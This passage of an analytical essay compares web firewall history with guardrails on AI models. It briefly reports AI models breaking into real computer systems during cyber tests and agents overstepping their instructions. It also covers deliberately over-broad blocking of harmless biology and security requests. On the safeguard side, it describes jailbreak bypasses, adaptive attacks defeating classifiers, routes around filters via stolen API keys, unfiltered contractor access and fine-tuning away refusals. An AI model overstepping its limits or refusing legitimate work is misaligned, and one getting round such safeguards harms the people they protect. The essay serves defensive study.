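| 23 December | Use the broad rule and the extended older rule together | Somebody had got past the broad rule, but the older one caught the attack |

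The older rule was not written for Log4j, but its pattern matched every exploit then known, provided the rule inspected the right request headers. The first failure occurred because the rule did not inspect those headers, which the maintainers had excluded from many strong rules since ordinary browsers put such strange text in them.

On 16 December the project invited the public to attack the new rules on a test server. OWASP CRS's *Public hunt for log4j log4shell evasions waf bypasses* (2021) lists four successes by early January. One exploited a mistake in how the broad rule selected its input. The older rule still caught two others. No rule detected the fourth, but it worked only where the application decoded the text before logging it. The maintainers couldn't check whether the submissions would work against Log4j itself and took the participants' word for it.

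The CRS project told its users that "CRS can only buy you time." They needed that time to patch Log4j. By 28 December researchers had reported four more vulnerabilities in it, and anyone keeping version 2 up to date had needed four upgrades in under three weeks. On 17 December the US government gave its civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

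Nobody knows how many break-ins the rules prevented in those weeks. The board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but no one collects reliable figures on exploitation, and filters are only one possible reason it was lower. The board also expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. A rule written for an emergency may therefore have to stay in place for years while attackers keep looking for variants.

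### React2Shell in December 2025

The same sequence began again four years later, on 3 December 2025, when the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw in its server components. The flaw let anyone run code on a vulnerable server with a single request. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, scanning and attacks began within hours. Cloudflare issued rules that blocked the attacks by default for free and paying customers, and added another to catch attacks that got around them.

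Black reported in *Reacting to Shells*, written for the security company VulnCheck, that there were nearly 100 working public exploits by 8 December, though many derived from one another. By 11 December, Cloudflare's exploit rules had matched requests 582 million times. Not all of these were attacks, since several of the most common senders identified themselves as security scanners. Cloudflare again told customers to install the corrected software and not to rely on its rules alone.

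### How guardrail operators retrain

Guardrail operators usually respond to a new jailbreak by retraining a classifier. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's SecWest talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, describes a complete cycle. His team had almost no real attacks to learn from at first, so it generated synthetic harmful prompts covering many combinations of an attacker's goal and the story used to disguise it. An automated judge checked the labels. The resulting classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what the goal is and which disguise it uses.

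After release, real attacks arrive too rarely and unpredictably to keep the classifier current, so Bolloju's team runs AI agents that continually invent new attacks and try them on the live classifier. The team adds confirmed misses to the next round of training, along with harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. It releases a new version only if that version still detects enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit.

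This release test matters more for a classifier than for a rule set, because retraining can change the classifier's decision on any prompt, including attacks it used to catch. Adding a firewall rule leaves the old rules unchanged, so it can cause false alarms but can't undo earlier protection.

Artificial training data also limits what the tests can show. If the same kind of model generates both the training and test attacks, a high score may mean only that the classifier has learned the patterns in that model's output. Bolloju reports that attacking the live system revealed confident misses and needless refusals that did not show up in the offline measurements. Sommer and Paxson's complaint about evaluation therefore still applies. Another of their objections does not, because a guardrail is trained on examples of harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

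In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model generate many similar ones, and retrained a classifier on the results. This quick update cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants of the strategies by a factor of more than 15. One example can protect against many attacks that nobody has yet tried, but the protection weakens as attacks differ more from that example.

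Those attackers did not adapt their attacks to the retrained classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence could defeat all 12 published defences they tested. The 2026 results for Anthropic's newer classifiers and Google's probes have not overturned this finding.

### Does a classifier generalise further than a signature?

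A trained classifier generalises further than a signature that looks for one string. It can recognise a request after a change of wording or language, and Anthropic's classifiers recognised some disguises that were absent from their training data. But the older Core Rule Set rule also generalised to a flaw its authors didn't know about, because it matched something the known attacks had in common. The broad rule of 15 December did this deliberately, by looking for features that its author thought every disguise needed.

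Log4j's source code shows what an attack requires, and the rule's author consulted it. Every variant of a harmful prompt shares a meaning, but no source code defines that meaning. A classifier may have learned the meaning, or it may have learned the phrasing and length typical of its training examples. Ordinary tests don't distinguish the two well. For instance, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, and the simplest probe failed only when the prompts became very long.

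Better evidence would come from freezing a classifier and a set of written rules on the same day, then testing both on attacks discovered later. Both would need the same false positive rate, because a filter can appear to generalise simply by blocking more. The study should report separate results for reworded attacks, new disguises and new strategies. It should also separate out attackers who could observe the filter's decisions and adjust, since published defences have done worst against them.

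### Why the cycle should recur in altered form

Firewall attackers and defenders fell into a cycle of variants and updates because defenders worked from examples of known attacks, while attackers could change anything the attack didn't need. The cycle should recur with guardrails, because their developers also work from examples and people can reword a request far more freely than they can change the syntax of a database query.

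A retrained guardrail classifier can block a whole family of related prompts, whereas an early firewall signature blocked one string, so simple rewording should stop working sooner than it did against firewalls. The remaining attackers will need new strategies or patient testing against the live filter. Retraining may also reopen a gap that the operator had already closed, a risk that adding a signature did not carry.

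## False alarms, computing cost and filters left switched off

Widening a filter to catch more variants of an attack usually makes it flag more harmless traffic too. Harmless traffic outnumbers attacks so heavily that even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Many firewall operators have responded by setting their filters to record attacks without blocking them, so even undisguised attacks get through.

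### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

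The same calculation applies to an intrusion detection system (IDS). Let *I* mean that an event is part of an intrusion, ¬*I* that it isn't, and *A* that the IDS raises an alarm. Bayes' rule gives

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)].

- P(I|A) is the share of alarms that are correct.
- P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to an intrusion.
- P(A|I) is the detection rate.
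- P(A|¬I) is the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that the system wrongly flags.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000. If an IDS detected every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a detection rate of 70%, 58% would still be correct. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even with perfect detection. The false positive rate matters more because it applies to the harmless records, which are nearly all of them.

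The site has one security officer, who also has other duties. Nobody had tested how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors Axelsson found published results for had false positive rates at least ten times too high for this site. Some signature systems came close to the target, but it was unclear whether they would do as well on real networks.

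Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a subjective estimate. The argument is still useful because anyone with better numbers can put them into the same formula.

### The same calculation for a guardrail

Suppose that one in 100,000 exchanges with a chatbot is harmful and that its guardrail catches 95% of those. The one-in-100,000 figure is illustrative. The detection rate is close to what Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in testing, but real attacks may be easier or harder to catch.

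Anthropic reported refusal rates of 0.38% for those classifiers and 0.05% for their successor. Treating these as false positive rates gives the following results for 10 million exchanges:

| | 0.38% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 0.25% | about 1.9% |

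For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, about 16% of the flags in the right-hand column would be correct, rather than 1.9%. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 95% to 70% would reduce the share of correct flags from 1.9% to 1.4%.

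A guardrail can still be worth using when nearly all its flags are wrong. An IDS alarm takes up an analyst's time, but a guardrail can act on its own flag, and a mistake usually means one refused answer. At the lower rate, the guardrail in this example refuses about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops, and at the higher rate it refuses 400. Either ratio may be acceptable if the harmful exchange would help someone build a biological weapon, but a shop that only wants a polite chatbot would probably accept neither.

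Wrong flags matter more when they have lasting consequences. If a provider closed an account after a single flag, it would be wrong about 98% of the time even at the lower rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem in network security with "waiting-time policies", in which the operator doesn't respond to every signal immediately. Guardrail operators can also wait for several flags before they act against a user. But one person's flags aren't independent, because someone who studies viruses for a living may trigger the same classifier every day.

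### Firewalls that only keep records

Running a new web application firewall (WAF) in log-only mode for a while is sensible, because the operator can find false alarms before they block any customers. However, the operator may never turn blocking on.

Poremba (2019) reported a survey in which 43% of organisations used their WAF only to generate alerts. This appears to be the Ponemon Institute survey covered in *Web Application Firewalls Aren't Doing the Job, Survey Finds* (Schwartz, 2019). Cequence Security, a company in the same market, sponsored that survey, which found that fewer than half of organisations were satisfied with their WAFs. In a separate report for Juniper Networks, the Ponemon Institute wrote that WAFs often run without blocking because of concerns about false positives, and that this seemed to be true of most installed WAFs.

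Grady and DeMattia (2021), in *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security*, asked 500 organisations what they had done about false positives in the previous 12 months. Of these, 53% had switched web security tools to log-only mode, 12% had turned tools off, 26% had done both, and 9% had done neither. Some respondents were asked a follow-up question, and 92% of them said they would be more likely to run the tools in blocking mode if false positives fell dramatically.

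An organisation counted towards the 79% if it took even one of its web security tools out of blocking mode for part of the year. The organisations used 11 such tools on average, so the figure isn't the share of WAFs that had stopped blocking. Fastly, which sells these tools, commissioned the survey, and the paper recommends buying a newer kind. It also states that 82% of respondents turned tools off within a month of installing them, but only 38% turned any off, so the 82% presumably refers to that smaller group. The 43% in the earlier survey is a more direct estimate of how many organisations left their WAF in log-only mode, though a vendor paid for that survey too.

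Base rates alone don't explain these decisions. Respondents reported an average of 53 alerts a day, of which 45% were false. That is a much lower share than Axelsson feared, probably because attackers probe public websites constantly. But a WAF's mistakes can also stop the business from working, and 46% of respondents said that false positives had taken applications offline for at least a few days.

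Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, explained the imbalance in commercial terms. A customer who gets a strange error on a payment page may go to a competitor, and the business loses the sale at once. If an attack gets past the filter, the business may not notice the damage until much later, or at all. Log-only mode avoids these lost sales but leaves the company exposed to attacks that the filter could have blocked.

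Operators can also leave blocking on but weaken individual rules, as the Core Rule Set's volunteers did with their Log4j drafts. This is often better because the other rules keep working. But each exception leaves part of the traffic unchecked, and a filter in blocking mode with many exceptions may protect much less than it appears to.

### When a filter can't keep up

Inspection takes time and memory, so a filter can only handle so much traffic. If it can inspect *C* requests a second and a larger number *R* arrive, the share it can't inspect is

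1 − *C*/*R*.

If a filter can inspect 1,000 requests a second and 4,000 arrive, it can't inspect 3,000 of them. A filter that fails open lets those 3,000 through to the application, while one that fails closed rejects them all, including the harmless ones. A passive IDS can only fail open, but the operator of an inline filter has to choose between the two.

An operator can limit how much of each request the filter reads. The operator can then either reject longer requests, which may break legitimate uploads, or forward them with the rest unchecked.

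Commercial pressure favours failing open for much the same reason it favours log-only mode. Customers notice an outage immediately, but notice an uninspected request only if it turns out to be an attack. Cloudflare's two-second limit on its detectors keeps a chatbot responsive, but a prompt that takes too long to analyse may get less scrutiny than an ordinary one.

A provider can set a different failure rule for each risk. A missed insult does little damage, so the provider could let its insult detector fail open while holding back any answer that its weapons classifier hasn't finished checking.

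### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an additional 0.38% of queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the added computing and refusals made the system less practical to deploy. The next design, the exchange classifier, was harder to get past but needed about 50% more computing than the old one.

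Anthropic then divided the work between two classifiers in an arrangement called a cascade. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, sending suspicious ones to the second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Only the second can trigger a refusal, so the first can raise false alarms fairly often without bothering users. Anthropic compares this to referring a customer's request to a manager instead of turning it down.

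The average computing cost per exchange is roughly

*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>,

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two classifiers and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the total is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for roughly 77% of that, so replacing it was the obvious way to save more.

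The final system uses the linear probe for the first stage, which adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of the previous total, which matches the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% for a system guarding Claude Opus 4.

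The final system refuses 0.05% of all queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those the probe escalates. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compare the four designs they tested, and the improvement in refusals is much smaller:

| Design | Added computing, relative to the old design | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
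| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the old design to the final one, though the two designs in between refused less than either. The final system's main advantages were that it needed little computing power and did better in red teaming. If the starting rate is 0.073%, the share of flags that are correct in the earlier example would rise only from about 1.3% to 1.9%.

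Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a month-long "shadow" deployment that began on 1 December 2025, which recorded the classifier's decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. This is a good use of log-only mode because it measures false alarms without disrupting users. The figure counts every query the system would have refused, including harmful ones, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are as rare as in the example.

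The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be refused much more often than the average of one query in 2,000.

A cascade can also miss more attacks than either classifier would alone, because the first must escalate a harmful exchange and the second must then agree. Anthropic therefore set the first stage of its earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red teaming. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, reproduces Anthropic's figures for a different cascade, which checks the actions of AI agents. Adding the second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. mbgsec agrees with Anthropic's decision to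 put fewer false positives first. That priority makes sense for a coding tool people use all day but might not for a weapons classifier.

Load can also become a problem again. If the probe suddenly flagged every exchange, the second classifier would receive about 18 times its usual traffic. The provider would need spare capacity, or would have to decide in advance whether to let the excess through unchecked or block it.

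According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic now uses a probe followed by a second classifier to check cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5. The checks also cover files, search results and other material the model reads.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Better classifiers haven't always reduced false alarms, because a provider can use the improvement to block more requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so harmful ones are less likely to, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only the probably harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

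When its classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user instead of simply refusing. This fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false positive rate.

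The per-session figure is also hard to compare with the 0.05%, which counts queries. If each exchange has the same independent chance *f* of triggering a fallback, the share of sessions of *n* exchanges with at least one fallback is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. For sessions of 20 exchanges, an *f* of 0.05% gives about 1% of sessions, and an *f* of about 0.26% gives 5%. Real sessions vary in length and flags tend to cluster, so these numbers only illustrate how much the unit matters.

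The disruption also depended heavily on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions triggered a refusal.

Anthropic had expected this in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative to a very broad filter was to delay the model by weeks or months. By August, the company had rewritten the rules the biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Professional work in areas such as virology still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but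 the filters still triggered more often than on Opus 5.

Anthropic also gives qualifying security professionals access to models with less blocking through its Cyber Verification Program, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. This reduces false alarms for many of the users most likely to trigger them, without weakening the filter for everyone else. It also makes the identity check part of the defence, since anyone who passes it dishonestly faces a weaker filter.

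Hiding a safeguard may also reduce false positives. Anthropic concealed some safeguards from Fable 5's users, and Willison quotes its explanation that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The company then apologised and made the safeguards visible, accepting that users should know which ones apply to them.

### Paused releases and pressure to loosen

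By November 2026, Anthropic had decided that a wide margin was no longer enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson, 2026). Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) attributes that delay to safety work too.

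The quoted statement gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests, or could meet one target only by failing the other. Anthropic treated an inadequate filter as a reason to hold back the product, whereas the WAF operators in the surveys mostly kept the application running and turned the filter down.

One reason may be that a missed attack had recently taken Anthropic's best public model off sale for more than two weeks, whereas a bypass might do a WAF operator no harm for months. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic said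 the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

Companies also face pressure to loosen their guardrails. Users complain about refusals, and SC Media counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 of Anthropic's coding tool wrongly flagging harmless material. That is a tiny number for a widely used product, but dissatisfied users can also leave without reporting anything. If a rival's model is as capable and refuses less, every false positive gives them a reason to switch. People harmed by a cyberattack may never have been customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, so their losses may not appear in its accounts.

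Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that good practice can also spread between companies. Anthropic has answered to public shareholders since 19 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on news of the delay. Investors might react differently to a longer pause while competitors kept releasing models.

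### Where guardrails are likely to stop blocking

Operators left WAFs in log-only mode because false alarms cost them money immediately, missed attacks often caused no visible loss, and blocking was easy to turn off. All three conditions hold for a business that adds a rented or downloaded guardrail to its own chatbot, especially if the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing answer. Many such guardrails will probably end up only logging, or with their most troublesome categories disabled.

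The pattern will probably recur in altered form among companies that run the most capable models. Governments can penalize these companies immediately for a missed attack, and continuous checking now takes little computing because of cascades, so the companies have less reason to switch off classifiers for weapons or cyberattacks. Pressure from users is instead likely to make them narrow what they block, exempt verified professionals and fall back to weaker models. Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic, and a provider facing stronger competition or less government attention could loosen its filters much further.

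## Requests that never reach the filter

Even a filter that parses every request correctly can block only attacks that reach it. In several well-known breaches, the attackers took a route the filter didn't cover, so better rules would not have helped.

Suppose a filter stops a share *d* of the attacks it inspects, and a share *u* of all attacks arrive by a route it doesn't cover. Overall it stops

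*d* × (1 − *u*).

If *d* is 95% and *u* is 10%, the filter stops 85.5% of attacks. Raising *d* to 99% would increase that to 89.1%, while closing the unfiltered route would increase it to 95%. In practice, *u* would probably rise above 10%, because any attacker who learns of the unfiltered route can use it.

### Servers that still answered directly

A company that rents a cloud-based web application firewall (WAF) usually has to change the public record that translates its website's name into a numerical internet address. Visitors who look up the name then get the firewall's address, and the firewall forwards acceptable requests to the company's own server, known as the origin. But the origin still has its own address, and anyone who knows it may be able to send requests there directly.

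*Maneuvering Around Clouds* (Vissers, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2015) measured how often outsiders could find the address of a website's real server, called the origin. It examined 17,877 websites that used five cloud security providers, and looked for eight kinds of leak, four of them previously unreported. Its tool checked that each address belonged to the site's real server, and found the origin of 71.5% of the sites.

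Many of the leaks came from ordinary administration. Some owners kept their server's old address after subscribing, although several companies sell access to archives of past addresses. Others briefly switched the service off for maintenance, and an address that leaked during that time remained useful until the owner changed it. Email was a harder problem because one common protection against forged email requires a domain's owner to publish the addresses that may send its mail. An owner whose web server also sent mail had to reveal the server's address or give up that protection.

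The study counted exposed sites but did not establish how many attackers used the exposed addresses. Wordfence's *Endpoint vs Cloud Security* reports that outsiders could directly reach the sites of 34% of 30,753 randomly chosen Cloudflare customers. Wordfence sells a competing product that runs on the website's own server, so it had an interest in the result. Its survey tried only one way of finding the address, which may explain why its figure is about half the earlier one.

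Organisations that control a whole block of internet addresses can avoid the problem by having their security provider announce the block as part of its own network. Traffic then goes through the filter even if the sender uses the origin's address. Most website owners have no such block, and changing the name record is the easier alternative.

### Encrypted traffic and trusted connections

An intrusion detection system (IDS) can receive a copy of every packet and still be unable to read the contents if they are encrypted. Scarfone and Mell warned in 2007 that network sensors could not detect attacks inside encrypted traffic. At the time, many websites encrypted little more than logins and payments, but by the late 2010s most web traffic was encrypted. Operators had to decrypt the traffic before inspecting it or inspect it on the computers that received it. Cloud filters decrypt traffic themselves,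 using a certificate for the customer's domain.

Decryption adds another part that can fail unnoticed. Equifax, a US credit bureau, had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but a certificate it needed had expired. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the traffic had passed uninspected for about ten months before attackers broke in. The attackers stayed for about 76 days in 2017 and took data on at least 145.5 million people. Equifax noticed the suspicious traffic only after it replaced the certificate.

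Filters at the edge of a network also miss attacks that start from a trusted connection. In 2013, thieves entered the network of the US retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Someone using a valid login can look much like its owner to a filter. Many organisations have since divided their internal networks into sections and begun to check connections between them.

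### Capital One's firewall

In the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, the attacker got in through the WAF. The criminal complaint describes a misconfigured firewall that let an outsider's commands reach a server and gave access to the bank's files in Amazon's cloud. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, reported that the firewall was ModSecurity.

An outsider could make the firewall send requests inside the bank's cloud account, and the firewall's own account had permission to list and read stored files. A WAF needs to receive and forward web requests, but it has little reason to read a bank's archive of credit card applications. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if an outsider could still make the firewall send requests.

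The intruder copied Capital One's data in March 2019, and the bank learned of it in July from an outside tip. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. A US banking regulator later fined the bank $80 million.

Guardrails that sit in front of a model can carry a similar risk. Such a guardrail may hold the customer's credentials for the model service so that it can forward prompts, and it handles every conversation in readable form. The customer should therefore give it as few permissions as possible, as with any other public-facing server.

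### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifier coverage in a risk report published on 14 August 2026. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and give feedback on the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

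Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking to make a known type of weapon. Such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers should have flagged went to reviewers. This was worse than log-only mode, which leaves a record.

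Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and another 378 came from red-teaming. That left 62, or about one for every two million exchanges. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the technology blog yage.ai, staff checked these by hand and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

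This is reassuring, but the search covered only the human side of each conversation, so it could easily have missed reconstruction attacks, which split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. However, a contractor had less reason to disguise a request when no classifier could block it, although the model's training could still have led it to refuse.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed the fault but considers similar gaps possible elsewhere. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi agrees that this possibility is the main worry. Anthropic now rates the overall biological risk as low but not negligible. It has also raised a risk rating from "very low" in its February report to "low".

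The February report came out while the gap was open. In it, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and access controls among its protections but did not assess the contractor route. Even if the classifiers had worked as described on every route it assessed, the conclusion about the company as a whole would still have been too favourable.

### Weaker safeguards for some users

Anthropic had always expected to give some users weaker safeguards. Under the tiered system it outlined in October 2024, it would first vet a partner's trustworthiness and intended use to make up for the weaker filter, but the contractors got the weaker filter without adequate vetting.

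Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals is closer to the plan. Since October 2026 it has offered three levels of access to newer models. Each approval covers one organisation's account and does not extend to an employee's personal account. Approval removes blocks only on work that could serve either attack or defence, and ransomware development and mass data theft remain blocked.

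Outside evaluators and some early partners also work with reduced safeguards, because capability tests would otherwise partly measure the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for the partners who have access to it. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model under different safeguards. A red-teaming result for the public chatbot is weak evidence about the protection on these other routes.

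Anyone who steals access to a less protected route also gets its weaker safeguards. A few contractors obtained an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) for Claude Mythos Preview and could then converse with it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi comments that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

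Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this can weaken a model's trained refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it. A guardrail outside the model can still check the customised model's answers if the provider connects the two. A linear probe may need retraining first, because fine-tuning can change the activations it reads.

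### Open weights and less protected models

People who download a model's weights can run it on their own equipment without going through a provider. The developer can publish a guardrail alongside the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but users can leave it out. The developer can't monitor what users do, close their accounts, or recall the copies if someone finds a flaw. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals.

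How much this undermines the guardrails on hosted models depends on how far open models lag behind. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report used outside data to put the lag at four to eight months. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If these gaps persist, a guardrail on the best hosted model keeps a given ability from a determined user for several months. That delay can help if defenders use it, as when web filters gave companies time to replace Log4j. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them unfiltered.

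Someone who meets a strong guardrail can also move to another hosted model, since safeguards vary between models. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more capable and more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos class, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

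That pattern could mean that attackers avoided the best-protected models, but it has simpler explanations. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was off sale for part of that month, so attackers had no public access to it for most of the period. The older models are also cheaper and may have been good enough for what the attackers wanted. In addition, the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. To find out whether guardrails push attackers elsewhere, researchers would need to follow the same people across several companies' models, and no single provider has that data.

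### Finding and closing the other routes

Website owners could protect an exposed origin server by setting it to refuse web requests from anywhere except the filter, so that knowing its address was no longer enough to bypass the filter. Several providers also recommended changing the address after subscribing, which removed the simplest leak. Vissers and colleagues advised owners and providers to combine suitable network settings with regular scans for exposed origins, because routine changes could expose an origin again.

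A provider that hosts a model can do the same by letting the model accept requests only through its guardrail stack and giving every exception an owner and an end date. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

This depends on a complete inventory, which is hard to compile. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access, looking for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It reported three incidents on 30 July. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set while gathering records for an outside evaluator, METR, so preparing for an outside check can itself reveal gaps in an inventory.

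An inventory also has to record whether the filter on each route is working. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending test inputs that the filter should catch and treating any that get through as a sign of failure. It also recommends continuing to log when someone turns off blocking. Administrators can test a WAF similarly with a fingerprinting tool, as Barnett's experiment with wafw00f showed.

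The test has to use the same route as the traffic it is meant to cover. A daily test through Anthropic's public chatbot could have passed for all eleven months while the contractors' traffic went unchecked, whereas one through the contractors' own systems should have revealed the fault within a day. If the traffic was spread evenly, about 400,000 exchanges would have gone unchecked by then, instead of 133 million.

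The same habit would help with internal filters. Anthropic's filters for removing certain transcripts from its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and staff noticed only when they investigated a recent model's behaviour. For external cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation and to block internet access by default. These measures are recent, and no published results yet show how many mistakes they prevent.

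### A pattern that has already recurred

Traffic could bypass even a carefully configured firewall because operators put the filter on one route, then kept or added others for maintenance, email or business partners. Language model providers also need separate routes for contractors, evaluators and trusted customers, and a single setting can remove the guardrail from one of these routes without affecting the rest.

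The pattern therefore recurs, almost unchanged for hosted models. Anthropic's contractor gap is the clearest public example, and other providers with as many kinds of access probably have gaps they haven't found or disclosed. Providers can close such gaps with the methods that worked for web servers, because they control every route to the models they host. Developers who release open weights can't do the same, because they can't make other people run their copies behind a filter.

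## Repairing the system behind the filter

A filter doesn't fix the flaw it protects, so the operator has to keep the filter working for as long as the flaw exists. The alternative is to repair the protected system so that the attack fails even when it gets through. Web developers did this for SQL injection, in which a visitor's text adds instructions to a database query. SQL injection still occurs, but the repair ended it wherever developers applied it.

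### Text that becomes a command

Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. Real database commands are in SQL, but an English one shows the problem just as well. The developer has written a command with a gap:

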